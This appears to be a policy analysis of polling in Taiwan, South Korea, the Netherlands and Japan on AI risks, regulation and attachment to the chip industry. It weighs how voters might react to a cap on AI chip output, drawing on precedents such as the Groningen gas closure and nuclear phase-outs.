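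None of this support required respondents to accept a trade-off, and regulating generative AI would burden Taiwan's own companies unusually little. The ministry's full study, 數位發展部's *114年數位近用研究報告* (2025), found that 72% of Taiwanese AI users mostly used ChatGPT and another 12% mostly used Google's Gemini. A law on generative AI would therefore largely affect American companies, whereas an output cap would affect TSMC. TWNIC's respondents supported training for people who use generative AI just as strongly (83.0%), which suggests that many of them were agreeing to sensible precautions in general.

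Parliament passed Taiwan's AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, after all these interviews had taken place. Legislators also gave ministries three months to assess AI's effects on human rights. The resulting report, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告*, covers equality, privacy, labour rights and free expression. It is unclear whether the law has satisfied the demand for regulation or whether people now want more.

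### Benefits, risks and who sees both

A phone survey of 1,171 adults in May 2025 included the clearest question about AI's overall effect: "In your opinion, does AI bring more benefits or more risks?" *The Public's Perceptions and Usage of AI in Taiwan* (Huang, 2025), a set of slides by a professor at National Chengchi University, presents the results. The slides are on the website of the National Development Council, the government's planning agency.

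| Answer | Share of those who answered (%) | Share of everyone interviewed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only benefits, or more benefits than risks | 56.6 | 51 |
| Equal benefits and risks | 22.0 | 20 |
| Only risks, or more risks than benefits | 21.4 | 19 |
| No answer | – | 10 |

The percentages on the slides leave out the tenth of the sample who gave no answer. Counting them lowers the positive share to barely half, but people who saw mainly benefits still outnumbered those who saw mainly risks by more than two to one.

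Other answers were more favourable. Among those who answered, 68% called AI trustworthy and 83% thought it improved the quality of life. They were less sure about AI in public services, where 65% expected an improvement and 33% a decline. Interviewers had described AI as technology that helps with everyday tasks, such as answering questions or drafting documents, which probably encouraged positive answers.

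In Huang's survey, men, younger people and the better educated saw more benefits relative to risks. In TWNIC's 2024 survey, people with degrees were especially likely to want government oversight, and TWNIC thinks this may be because they are more aware of the risks. That explanation fits poorly with Huang's survey, where the better educated were more positive on every measure, including trust.

Both findings make sense if educated people see more benefits and more risks in AI. The Taiwan Social Change Survey, a long-running study by Academia Sinica, the national academy, provides evidence for this. In its 2019 round, which included questions on technology and risk, nearly 65% of respondents thought the development of AI benefited society. The sociologist Fan Gang-Hua sorted respondents into four groups by attitude, and the Taiwan Empirical Survey Data Platform's *Does Occupation Affect Views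 on AI?* (2025) gives some of the results by occupation. Among professionals, 79% had what Fan calls a love-hate relationship with AI, recognising its advantages while worrying about its social effects. The shares were similar among technicians (77%) and clerical staff (78%).

Frontline workers were more likely than others to fear that AI would help criminals exploit personal data. But only 12.5% of them belonged to the group defined by that fear, while 28% were content to let AI take its course. Skilled tradespeople were more likely than others to worry about violent uses of AI, but only 14% did. The interviews took place three years before ChatGPT, so the exact shares are out of date. The pattern may have lasted, since educated Taiwanese in the newer surveys also like AI and want rules for it.

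Having an educated, ambivalent public could help supporters of a cap, because such people already believe AI has drawbacks. But they also use it the most. In 2025, 87% of people with postgraduate degrees had used generative AI in the previous three months, according to TWNIC, compared with 43% of everyone interviewed. They would probably be the first to notice if a cap made AI services more expensive.

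### Which dangers people name

The Ministry of Digital Affairs asked about AI's dangers in a phone survey of 1,172 people aged 12 and over in October and November 2025. Respondents who had heard of AI could choose more than one danger. The ministry reports that 70% to 71% chose each of the top three, which were leaks of private data, copyright infringement and false information. Another 42% chose bias and discrimination, and 9% saw none of these problems.

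In an experiment, TWNIC told some internet users that generative AI "will" produce misinformation or leak private data, and told others that it "may". It then asked how much this would affect them and how much it would affect other people.

| Share who saw a greater risk (%) | To themselves | To other people |
|---|---|---|
| AI "will" produce bias or misinformation | 20 | 62 |
| AI "may" produce bias or misinformation | 17 | 61 |
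| AI "will" leak private data | 37 | 60 |
| AI "may" leak private data | 39 | 62 |

TWNIC's *Digital Empowerment Beyond Access* concludes that people worry much more about privacy than about misinformation, but this is true only of the risks to themselves. They worry equally about the two risks to other people, as in the ministry's survey. Most respondents seem to believe that false information fools other people, while a data leak could happen to anyone.

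TWNIC also advises officials to say "will" when warning about misinformation and "may" when warning about privacy. The evidence for this advice is very thin. Responses to the two wordings differ by about three points, which could be due to chance even if half of the internet users surveyed had heard each version.

Neither survey lists fraud as a separate danger, but it drives much of the worry about privacy and misinformation. The Taipei Times reported in December 2024 on a National Taiwan University study in which more than 90% of people said they had encountered disinformation, mostly from scammers. Between 80% and 90% supported anti-disinformation laws aimed at social media platforms. A Taiwanese respondent who ticks "false information" may therefore be thinking of a fake investment advert with a celebrity's face rather than propaganda.

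In TWNIC's 2025 survey, 66% thought there was a serious threat from cognitive warfare, which in Taiwan usually means Chinese attempts to manipulate what people believe. A year earlier, 75% thought a foreign cyberattack on the government or infrastructure was likely within 12 months, and 51% lacked confidence in the government's cyber defences. Those questions weren't about AI, however. TVBS News also reports that more than half were unfamiliar with the idea that foreign powers might influence opinion through video creators.

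Job loss seems to be less of a concern than in South Korea, but the survey questions differ too much to be sure. About one in three Taiwanese workers thinks automation or AI might replace their own job. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs attributes this fairly low share to the nature of their work, since 44% of workers use a computer or the internet for less than half of their tasks or not at all. People who feel safe in their own jobs can still expect AI to eliminate other people's, and data from the International Social Survey Programme suggest that general worry about jobs is common in Taiwan as well.

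No Taiwanese survey seems to have listed all these dangers together. Answers to separate questions suggest that people's main worries for themselves are data leaks and fraud, and their main worry for society is false information, some of it from China. These worries are a weak argument for a cap, since scammers and propagandists can use existing chips.

### Extinction, loss of control and slowing AI

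The published results from TWNIC, the ministry and Huang contain no question about human extinction, losing control of AI or slowing its development. A Taiwanese newspaper or university may have asked one. Without such a figure, the kind of calculation that the extinction question allowed for South Korea isn't possible for Taiwan.

*Ethical Concerns with Regards to Artificial Intelligence* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is based on phone interviews with 1,200 people in Taiwan aged 20 to 70. The interviews covered transparency, fairness, privacy, accountability and "nonmaleficence", the principle that AI shouldn't harm people. Respondents cared most about nonmaleficence, and they tended to support strict regulation. The interviewers asked about concrete situations, including driverless cars and medical decisions. Respondents held AI developers responsible for the cars and the hospital responsible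 for the medical decisions. They were thinking about accidents, so the study isn't evidence that they feared a catastrophe.

People's beliefs about what AI can do give a better hint. In a late 2025 survey by the Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部), 81% of those who had heard of AI said it did some jobs very well but couldn't fully replace human judgement and creativity. Only 8% thought it could already replace people almost completely. Asked how AI works, 13% said it could think and create freely like a human brain. People who see AI as this limited have little reason to fear a takeover soon, but they could still fear what comes later, and these questions covered only the present.

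Those answers are now a year old and predate the warnings of September 2026. The public has had more contact with AI since then. Focus Taiwan's *Around 70% of Taiwanese use AI agents on weekly basis* (2026) describes a survey by the payment company Mastercard, in which 57% said they would let an AI agent search for products and buy them after the user confirmed. The 70% in the title is far above the 44% who had ever used an AI tool in the ministry's survey nine months earlier. Some of the difference is probably real growth, but a survey about shopping habits may also have reached keener users. Mastercard asked about convenience, not danger.

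### How Taiwan compares with the other three

At least two surveys asked all four publics the same question about AI in general, but both predate ChatGPT. Opinion in Taiwan was close to that in Japan and South Korea in Pew's 2019 and 2020 survey, which supplied the data for Rice and Wu's *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the 2019 World Risk Poll, which covered 142 countries, fewer than a quarter of people in each of those three places expected AI to do more harm than good, according to Vision of Humanity's *Lloyd's Register World Risk Poll Snapshot*.

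A newer comparison has to combine different surveys. Huang's question about benefits and risks resembles one in the 2026 Ipsos AI Monitor, in which 38% of Dutch, 50% of Japanese and 67% of South Korean respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Taiwan's share is 51% if people who didn't answer count against AI. It is 68% if they are left out and those who saw equal benefits and risks are split evenly between the two sides. So Taiwan could be about level with Japan, with South Korea, or anywhere in between.

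Even the lowest of these Taiwanese figures is 13 points above the Dutch one. Huang's favorable description of AI and the difference between phone interviews and online panels may explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it, so Taiwanese people are probably more positive about AI than the Dutch.

The closest match to Taiwan's figures on regulation comes from Japan, where about 77% of respondents thought AI needed regulation in a study published in 2023. Taiwan's figures of 73% and 83% are on either side of that, so the two publics look similar. There is no comparable Taiwanese figure for trust in the government to regulate AI effectively, on which the Dutch and Japanese differed clearly. The closest is the 2024 majority for government oversight, but people who want oversight may not trust the government to do it well.

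## What voters think of their chip industry

Pessimists about a cap expect voters to defend chipmakers. Taiwan is the best place to test this, because pollsters there have asked about TSMC repeatedly since Donald Trump began pressing it to build in the United States. They have asked where chips should be made and whether chips keep the island safe, but apparently not whether the world should make fewer of them. For South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, the evidence below is about who gains and loses from the industry, which is a weaker guide to opinion than a poll.

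### TSMC's factories abroad

In February 2025 a Taiwanese foundation asked whether the economics ministry should let TSMC transfer its 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced, to the United States if Trump pressed harder. Taipei Times reports that 84.8% said no and 10.9% said yes. The true level of opposition was probably lower. Respondents were recruited through Facebook adverts, the question presented the transfer as giving in to a demand, and the foundation's chairman, Johnny Chiang, is a leading opposition politician.

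Opinion looked evenly split a few weeks later. On 3 March TSMC's chairman announced at the White House that the company would invest another $100 billion in America. The Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation then phoned 1,079 randomly selected adults and asked whether they were glad about the decision and whether it would help relations with the United States (*國際情勢巨變下的台灣政局*, 2025).

| Share (%) | Glad | Not glad | Helps US ties | Doesn't help |
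|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Progressive Party (DPP, governing) | 63 | 25 | 83 | 13 |
| Kuomintang (KMT, main opposition) | 23 | 73 | 39 | 59 |
| Taiwan People's Party (TPP) | 34 | 61 | 48 | 50 |
| No party | 33 | 42 | 55 | 31 |
| Everyone | 43 | 44 | 62 | 32 |

At least 19% of respondents thought the investment would help relations but weren't glad about it. Some may have thought it was worth accepting for American goodwill.

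The party gap matters more for a cap. Four days before the interviews began, President Lai Ching-te appeared with TSMC's chairman to explain the plan, and most of Lai's supporters approved of it. If they were following his lead, voters' attachment to TSMC can change, and a governing party could persuade its own voters to accept some loss for the sake of security. Opposition voters would be much harder to persuade.

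Unease about TSMC leaving persisted. In a September 2025 poll by the newspaper UDN, half of respondents believed the company was becoming US-focused (Çıtak, 2025). When Taiwan agreed a trade deal with Washington in January 2026, the vice premier insisted that the deal was "not an industrial relocation", according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026). TSMC has since promised more, bringing the total to $265 billion and 12 advanced factories, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Respondents in March 2025 were therefore answering about a much smaller move than the one now under way.

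People who want the factories to stay in Taiwan may or may not mind if those factories make fewer chips. Suppose Taiwan makes 80 of every 100 advanced chips and its American plants make the other 20. Under a cap of 90, Taiwan's share would rise to 89% if only the American plants cut production, stay at 80% if both cut by the same percentage, and fall to 78% if only Taiwan cut. A voter who worries about TSMC leaving might like the first option, but Washington would resist it.

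### Chips and American protection

In Chiang's poll, 62.5% agreed that the chip industry was a "silicon shield" that would bring in the United States and other Western countries if China attacked. A larger share, 83.8%, agreed that it helped protect Taiwan from Chinese military threats. So at least 21% thought the industry protected Taiwan but did not agree that it would bring in other countries. They may have thought that China needs the chips too, or that the industry pays for weapons.

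Belief in the silicon shield is easier to understand alongside falling confidence in the United States. The clearest trend comes from American Portrait, an Academia Sinica phone survey in which the share of respondents who called the United States credible fell from about 45% in 2021 to 34% in January 2026, according to Taipei Times. The German Marshall Fund's *Taiwan's Growing Distrust of the United States* points to Trump's tariffs as a likely cause of the loss of confidence in 2025.

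More than 70% of Taiwanese believe the island couldn't defend itself in a war, according to a January 2026 survey (Huang and Pan, 2026, *Most Taiwanese doubtful of self-defense*). Poll results differ on whether Taiwanese expect America to fight. The table compares two April 2026 results, from The Star's *Trump effect?* (2026) and Brookings' *How partisan is Taiwan's security debate?*, with earlier ones from the Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation.

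| Date | Source | Expect US help (%) | Don't expect it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 to October 2021 | Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation | Over 60 | – |
| November 2024 | Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation | 30 | 57 |
| March 2025 | Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation | 39 | 52 |
| April 2026 | The Star | Under 25 | 57 |
| April 2026 | Brookings | 35 | 40 |

The Brookings survey asked about American aid in general and allowed a neutral answer, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others. The overall trend since 2021 is clear, but the changes within that period are not. According to APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*, the political scientist Wen-Chin Wu found that belief that America would defend Taiwan fell by about ten points after Trump's election, though more than half still expected it to. The Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation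 recorded a nine-point rise between November 2024 and March 2025. Confidence may have dropped sharply at the election and then partly recovered.

It's unclear how this affects support for a cap. People who no longer count on Washington may be more determined to keep the chip industry, since it is one of the few things that could still make others care about Taiwan. But if they think America won't come whatever happens, they have less reason to believe in a shield that works by bringing America in. APARC reports that respondents were sharply divided over whether TSMC's investment in the United States makes Taiwan safer. Some thought it deepened the friendship, and others that it gave away Taiwan's leverage.

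Security pollsters often don't ask about chips. *More in Taiwan favour goodwill to Beijing over defence ties with US* (Zhang, 2026) describes a May 2026 poll by a government-funded defence institute on the most important way to keep Taiwan safe. Self-reliant defence got 44.9%, goodwill towards China 29.7% and closer cooperation with the United States 11.8%. Chips weren't among the three named answers. The questionnaire for Duke University's *2025 Taiwan National Security Studies Survey* (2025) doesn't mention TSMC or chips, but it includes a question on whether people would support independence if this severely damaged the economy. A pollster could similarly ask whether people would support a cap if it damaged the economy.

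The closest evidence from Taiwan on how support changes when a question mentions cost comes from polling on defence spending. Wu found that support for a bigger budget fell sharply when the question mentioned higher taxes. Mentioning an American request also reduced support. In January 2026, 53.5% wanted to raise defence spending to 3% of GDP and 31.1% didn't, but when the increase was "in response to a US request", the figures were 49.7% and 40%, which cut supporters' lead from 22 points to ten. A cap that looked like an American demand would probably lose support in the same way, and could lose more because it would also reduce TSMC's sales.

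### A boom that many Taiwanese don't share

Taiwan's economy grew by 12.93% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, mainly because of exports of chips and AI servers. *台湾の高成長に死角はないか* (Maruyama, 2026), a report from a Japanese research company, names widening inequality as the biggest risk to that growth.

Bruyas (2026) reports in *Taiwan's two economies* that tech workers make up about 12% of the workforce and that many earn more than NT$100,000 a month (about $3,200), while workers in traditional industries earn barely a third as much. A cap would therefore not affect most workers' pay, at least at first. It might later, if engineers spent less in shops and restaurants or the government collected less tax.

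Voters seem to reward the government for the boom. In a May 2026 poll by the broadcaster TVBS (2026), satisfaction with the government's economic record was 46%, up 12 points in a year. Bruyas (2026), in *TVBS Poll*, attributes a rise in President Lai's approval from 32% to 38% almost entirely to this, though the fact that both rose doesn't prove that one caused the other. Even so, 47% were dissatisfied with the economic record despite double-digit growth, and these voters are open to the argument that the chip boom mostly benefits other people.

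Pride in the chip industry is harder to measure. In April 2025 nearly 70% of respondents wanted Morris Chang, TSMC's 93-year-old founder, to represent Taiwan in tariff talks with the United States, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan public backs Morris Chang for tariff negotiations* (2025). They clearly respected Chang, but they may just have wanted a good negotiator. That respect could even help a cap if Chang or someone of similar standing endorsed it.

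### South Korea's shareholders

A cap would hurt many South Koreans' savings. About five million people, roughly a tenth of the population, held small stakes in Samsung Electronics in mid-2025. The National Pension Service, which manages retirement savings for most of the workforce, also owns 7% to 8% of both Samsung and SK Hynix. Share prices would react the day a cap was announced, long before any factory made fewer chips, so these people would notice it sooner than almost anyone else.

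Chip workers each have more at stake. In September 2025 SK Hynix agreed to pay a tenth of its operating profit in bonuses, with no upper limit. On that year's profit of about 47 trillion won, this came to well over 100 million won (about $70,000) per employee. People on ordinary salaries might be proud of the company and still resent the bonuses. Higher memory prices during the boom have also made phones and computers more expensive for South Koreans.

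In January 2026 South Korea's parliament passed a special act to support chipmakers, but left out the exemption from the 52-hour limit on the working week that companies had wanted for their researchers and unions had opposed. Residents in several provinces have also fought the power lines that would supply a huge new group of chip factories in Yongin, south of Seoul. In both disputes, opponents resisted particular demands from the industry because they wanted fair hours or a different route for a power line, and few of them were asking for the country to make fewer chips.

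### ASML and the Eindhoven region

The Netherlands has a smaller group of people with a direct stake in the chip industry. More than half of ASML's roughly 44,000 employees work in the Netherlands, mostly around Eindhoven. They make up about one in 400 Dutch workers, although suppliers employ many more. Dutch people also own part of ASML through their pension funds, but those funds invest around the world, so a fall in ASML's share price would hardly change anyone's pension.

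ASML's growth has needed public money. In 2024, after the company suggested it might expand abroad, the national government and regional partners put together €2.5 billion, about €140 per Dutch resident, for housing, transport, technical education and the electricity grid around Eindhoven. Voters in Groningen could reasonably ask why one region gets so much, while those in Eindhoven may welcome the jobs but struggle to buy homes because they are competing with well-paid engineers.

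Jobs at ASML don't depend only on its sales. In January 2026 it announced about 1,700 job cuts, mostly in the Netherlands, even though its order book was very strong. Unions would surely try to blame a cap for every later redundancy, but these cuts would make that harder.

Dutch voters may want ASML to stay in the country and still accept limits on its sales to China, since ministers can justify those limits on security grounds. A cap would also restrict sales to friendly countries, which ministers would have to justify on other grounds.

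### Public money and local strain in Japan

Japan is attached partly to a chip industry it hopes to rebuild. By 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido, and up to ¥1.2 trillion to two TSMC factories in Kumamoto, in the south-west. Together these commitments come to about ¥23,000 ($150) per resident.

Taxpayers who think Rapidus will fail might be glad of a reason to stop paying for it. Those who support it would want a return, but the cap could easily prevent one, depending on its design. If negotiators divided production according to past output, Taiwan and South Korea would get nearly all of it and Rapidus almost nothing. Japanese voters could fairly complain that the agreement preserved their competitors' lead just as Japan was trying to catch up.

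The industry's growth is already causing problems in Kumamoto. About a million people in the area drink groundwater, and some residents worry that chip factories will deplete or pollute it. Traffic near the first plant became so bad that in 2025 TSMC's chairman blamed it for delaying the second. In Kikuyo, where the first plant is, and neighbouring Ozu, commercial land prices rose by more than 30% in 2023, which helps landowners but hurts renters.

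People with these complaints don't necessarily favour a cap. The first Kumamoto plant makes older kinds of chips for cars and cameras, which a limit on AI chips wouldn't affect. The second is more relevant, since TSMC said in February 2026 that it planned to make 3-nanometre chips there. Residents who want less traffic might accept a delay to that plant, but a wider road would probably satisfy them just as well.

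### How attachment could turn into opposition

Wages give a small number of people a strong reason to oppose a cap. These workers live close together, belong to unions and can put pressure on local politicians. Tax revenue affects everyone, but voters rarely notice it unless the government says which school or hospital will lose money. In Taiwan, the obvious example of spending that could be cut is defence, because a self-reliant military needs funding and chip companies pay a lot of tax.

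Voters who own shares in chip companies would see a cap as a personal loss rather than a distant policy. Pride is easy to express, so it may produce angry speeches without changing many votes. Concern about security is the greatest threat to a cap, because voters who would accept a lower income might still refuse any increase in the risk of invasion.

| Evidence for each effect | Taiwan | South Korea | Netherlands | Japan |
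|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Pay gap | Size of bonuses | Number of jobs | Inference only |
| Tax revenue | Polls on defence and taxes | Inference only | Inference only | Cost of subsidies |
| Share ownership | Inference only | Number of shareholders | Pension holdings | Inference only |
| Pride | One indirect poll | Inference only | Inference only | Inference only |
| Security | Several polls | Inference only | Inference only | Inference only |
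| Resentment or local strain | Pay gap and economic polls | Power-line disputes | Housing pressure | Water, traffic and land prices |

Taiwan's security argument is the best documented, though polls there measure whether people believe the chip industry protects Taiwan, not whether they would give up sales. South Korean share ownership is the next best documented, because the number of people affected is large and known. The Dutch and Japanese evidence suggests weaker national attachment, but this inference rests only on the benefits being more local or further in the future, not on any measure of how strongly people feel.

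### Would scarcity protect profits?

All these objections assume that a cap would make the chip industry poorer, which it wouldn't if scarcity pushed chip prices up far enough.

Suppose a cap reduces output by a fraction $x$, and a chipmaker keeps a fraction $m$ of the price after paying the costs that rise with each extra chip, such as materials. Its profit stays the same if the price rises by

$$r = \frac{m\,x}{1-x}$$

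The price doesn't have to rise enough to keep revenue level, because the company also saves the cost of the chips it doesn't make. The following results are for an illustrative $m$ of 60%.

| Cut in output | Price rise that keeps revenue level | Price rise that keeps profit level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 7% |
| 30% | 43% | 26% |
| 50% | 100% | 60% |

Real chipmakers probably fall between the two columns, because they must keep paying for factories and machines they have already bought. With a 10% cut and the 60% margin, profit would not fall as long as each 1% rise in price reduced demand by less than about 1.6%.

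There is little evidence on how far prices would rise. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) cites estimates that a major disruption of Taiwanese production could raise American prices for logic chips, the kind that do calculations, by more than 50%. If output fell by a third and prices rose by half, total revenue wouldn't change. But a cap announced years ahead would probably raise prices less than a sudden disruption, because customers would have time to use chips more efficiently or find substitutes instead of panic buying.

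Memory makers have more to gain from a cap than TSMC does. TSMC has so little competition at the leading edge that it could already make fewer chips and charge more if it thought that would be profitable. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron compete with each other, so each hesitates to cut output alone. When all three cut production during the glut of 2023, prices recovered. Samsung also pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing memory prices, which suggests that it expected to profit from coordination. A cap would legally impose some of the same restraint. The factories could also make more ordinary memory for phones and computers, which would reduce the loss further and might please consumers.

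Chipmakers wouldn't necessarily receive the extra money. Nvidia sells the finished processors, so it could raise its own prices and pay TSMC and SK Hynix no more than before. Governments could prevent this by giving production permits to the manufacturers, or by auctioning the permits and spending the proceeds. An auction would give voters some compensation for the loss, though the companies would strongly oppose it.

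The biggest difficulty is growth. If output would otherwise have doubled, a cap at the current level amounts to a 50% cut, and prices would have to be 60% higher than without the cap for the industry to earn the same profit. A government could truthfully say that profits hadn't fallen, even if the industry had missed out on a large amount of profit from growth.

Stable profits wouldn't protect everyone who depends on the chip industry either. Shareholders and governments might lose nothing, but a company that can't expand needs fewer builders and new engineers. ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose orders for new machines. Nearly a quarter of ASML's 2024 sales came from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already owned, and that business could survive a cap. The rest would depend on how often chipmakers replaced old machines.

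## Earlier decisions to limit a valuable industry

No government has capped chip output, so there is no record of how voters react to losing that income. But all four governments have closed, or tried to close, part of their energy supply, and voters had years to react to the cost. The Netherlands and Japan have also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment since 2023.

### The Groningen gas field

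The Dutch state closed the Groningen gas field, one of the largest in the world. *Groningers before Gas*, the report of a parliamentary committee of inquiry, puts the state's revenue from 60 years of extraction at about €363 billion. Extracting the gas compacts the sandstone that held it, which makes old faults slip. By early 2023 this had caused 1,594 earthquakes, and residents had filed more than 267,000 damage claims.

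The government took decades to change policy in response to the harm. A quake shook the area around the city of Assen in 1986, but NAM, the company that extracted the gas, denied any connection until 1993. The strongest quake, of magnitude 3.6, struck in 2012. Output still rose in 2013, and ministers started lowering the annual limit only after that. The committee concluded that money had dominated decisions about the gas and that the interests of people in Groningen had counted for too little.

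By 2016 most Dutch people wanted gas extraction to end. Kanne and Versteeg (2016), in *Opiniepeiling Gaswinning en gasgebruik*, surveyed 1,500 people online for the environmental group Milieudefensie. At first 73% said the government should stop extraction. This rose to 85% after respondents read that the gas had earned the state hundreds of billions of euros, and that it also caused earthquakes and carbon emissions.

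This comes close to showing support among people who know the cost, but the text mentioned no tax rise or spending cut, and it said annual revenue had already fallen from over €12 billion to just over €4 billion. Views were also less firm than the 85% suggests. Given a choice of speeds, 60% wanted a gradual end to extraction and only 22% wanted to stop as soon as possible. Yet 49% agreed that extraction should continue while owners made buildings earthquake-proof, so at least 31% wanted it to end at one of those speeds and also agreed that it should continue during that work.

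In 2018 the cabinet promised to end extraction by 2030, and it later brought the date forward. Then Russia invaded Ukraine and gas prices rose sharply. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that the field had produced 4.5 billion cubic metres in the year to October 2022, although it could supply about 25 billion. The other 20.5 billion cubic metres contain roughly 200 terawatt-hours of energy. They would have sold for €4 billion at a typical pre-crisis price of €20 per megawatt-hour, and for €20 billion, or about 2% of Dutch GDP, at €100, a little below the average market price that year. The true loss was smaller, because so much extra gas would have lowered the price. Most of the money would have gone to the state.

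The Dutch government accepted the loss from limiting gas extraction in Groningen. Its *Does less Russian gas mean more gas from Groningen?* (2022) proposed replacing Russian gas with other supplies and lower consumption. The responsible minister, Hans Vijlbrief, said he would allow more extraction only if hospitals couldn't heat their buildings or people's safety was at risk. Production stopped in October 2023, and parliament made the closure permanent in 2024.

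Public opinion was less steady.

| Date | Position | Netherlands (%) | Groningen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | End extraction, at once or gradually | 82 | 85 |
| March 2022 | Drilling in Groningen again is acceptable | 55 | 42 |
| March 2026 | Reopening the field is a good idea | 47 | 36 (all northern provinces) |
| April 2026 | Keep wells available for emergencies | 60 | 44 |

The 2022 figures come from Kanne and van der Schelde's *Oorlog in Oekraïne* (2022), which reports a poll taken less than two weeks after the invasion. The Groningen figure is based on only 90 people, so the lead over the 31% who disagreed could be due to chance. Motivaction conducted the March 2026 poll during the war in Iran, and NL Times' *Majority in Netherlands supports keeping Groningen gas wells* (2026) reports the April poll. The polls' questions differ too much to show a trend after 2022, but the results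 show that many people who wanted extraction to end in peacetime would accept some of it in a crisis.

Most of the compensation went to people the industry had harmed, not to those who lost money when it closed. *Parliamentary inquiry into natural gas extraction Groningen* puts the cabinet's allocation after the inquiry at €13 billion. The government also helped households across the country with energy bills, including through a temporary price cap in 2023, but it did so because of the war.

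The closure has lasted so far, but it has become more controversial. EenVandaag's *Gasvoorraad nog erg leeg* (2026) reports that the country has imported 80% of its gas since the field closed, and that its gas stores were only 19% full in June 2026. JA21, a right-wing opposition party, wants to keep some wells as an emergency reserve, which would require extracting small amounts of gas to keep them working. OOG Groningen's *Overheden Groningen en Noord-Drenthe willen dat JA21 wetsvoorstel over gaswinning intrekt* (2026) reports that regional and local authorities urged the party in October to drop its bill.

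### South Korea's citizen jury on two reactors

South Korean President Moon Jae-in took office in 2017 after promising to cancel two reactors under construction, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. According to Nuclear Engineering International, builders had finished 29.5% of the work and spent 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion) when construction stopped. The government estimated that cancelling the project would cost 2.6 trillion won in all, including about 1 trillion won in compensation to contractors.

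Moon left the decision to a group of citizens. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017), a committee interviewed about 20,000 people by phone, then randomly selected 500, taking account of the country's demographics. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, reports that 478 people attended an orientation on 16 September and received a 70-page book in which supporters and opponents of the reactors each wrote a chapter. It adds that 471 stayed to vote after a three-day session in October. *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) reports that 59.5% chose to resume construction and 40.5% to abandon it.

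The committee asked the participants for their views at several stages.

| Stage | Resume (%) | Abandon (%) | Undecided (%) | Resume, among those decided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone survey, August and September | 36.6 | 27.6 | 35.8 | 57 |
| Start of the final session | 44.7 | 30.7 | 24.6 | 59 |
| End of the final session | 57.2 | 39.4 | 3.3 | 59 |
| Final vote, with no undecided option | 59.5 | 40.5 | – | 59.5 |

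Support for the reactors rose by 23 points, but the last column barely changes because undecided people split in almost the same proportions as those who had already taken a side. Many people could also have changed their minds in opposite directions without it showing in these totals. Support rose far more among people in their twenties, from 18% to 57%, which suggests that the arguments persuaded some groups.

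So a large undecided group wouldn't necessarily shift the balance of opinion on a cap toward support or opposition. At least 31% of South Koreans had no clear view on the extinction statement in 2023. If they learned more about a cap, they might divide as everyone else had.

The participants also voted on the country's energy policy, and 53% wanted it to rely less on nuclear power. Many were therefore willing to limit the industry's growth but not to scrap two reactors that were almost a third complete. A cap set near current chip output would similarly limit growth without closing existing factories, whereas closing a finished factory at Samsung or SK Hynix would waste far more than 1.6 trillion won.

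Moon accepted both results. The decision to finish the reactors stood, but the next president, Yoon Suk Yeol, abandoned the nuclear phase-out in 2022. Moon's limit on future reactors lasted less than five years, even though a carefully informed group of citizens had backed it.

### Taiwan's nuclear phase-out

After the Democratic Progressive Party won power in 2016, Taiwan's government closed the island's nuclear reactors by letting each one's 40-year licence expire. Nuclear power had once supplied about a fifth of the island's electricity, according to van Evert's *Referendum in Taiwan fails* (2025). The last reactor, Maanshan 2, supplied about 3% when it shut down on 17 May 2025. The plants belonged to Taipower, a state company, so the government had no private owner to compensate.

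Taiwanese voters had three chances to object to the phase-out of nuclear power. In 2018, 59% voted to remove the 2025 phase-out deadline from the law, but the government kept the policy, as World Nuclear Association's *Taiwan, China* notes. In 2021, 53% voted against finishing a fourth plant. In August 2025, they voted on whether the Maanshan plant should keep operating once regulators confirmed it was safe.

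Focus Taiwan's *Referendum on extending No. 3 nuclear power plant operation defeated* (2025) reports 4.34 million votes in favour and 1.51 million against, which means 74% of valid votes were in favour. But a referendum in Taiwan also needs the support of a quarter of all eligible voters, roughly five million people, and the yes side fell about 660,000 short. Turnout was 29.5%, so about 85% of those who voted would have had to vote yes for the referendum to pass.

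The 74% probably overstates support among the whole public. Opponents could help defeat the proposal by either voting against it or staying home, whereas supporters had to vote. Li, Ho and Chen also point to voter fatigue in *Analyzing the Narratives Behind Taiwan’s Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum*, because the vote came less than a month after a large recall election. Even so, among people who cared enough to vote, supporters outnumbered opponents by almost three to one.

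Taiwan's nuclear phase-out may not last. Dawn's *Taiwanese vote against restarting nuclear plant* (2025) reports that the closure increased worries about relying on imported fuel to power homes and the chip industry. *Majority Vote For Restart Of Taiwan Reactor* (Dalton, 2025) adds that President Lai was open to reconsidering nuclear power if it proved safe. In November 2025, the economics ministry judged a restart of Maanshan feasible, subject to safety checks.

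The rules for changing a policy can therefore matter as much as the number of people who dislike it. If a Taiwanese government had already agreed to a cap, opponents would need about five million votes to overturn it by referendum. Supporters would need as many votes if the government had to hold a referendum before joining.

### Japan after Fukushima

Three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan was idle, although no law had closed the rest of them. Each reactor had to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident most operators couldn't get approval to restart. They had to meet stricter safety standards and get the consent of local politicians.

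The government estimated that the shutdown added ¥3.6 trillion to the cost of imported fuel in the 2013 fiscal year, about 0.7% of GDP. By the following year, household electricity prices were about 25% higher than before the accident. In polls, opponents of restarts continued to outnumber supporters for about a decade.

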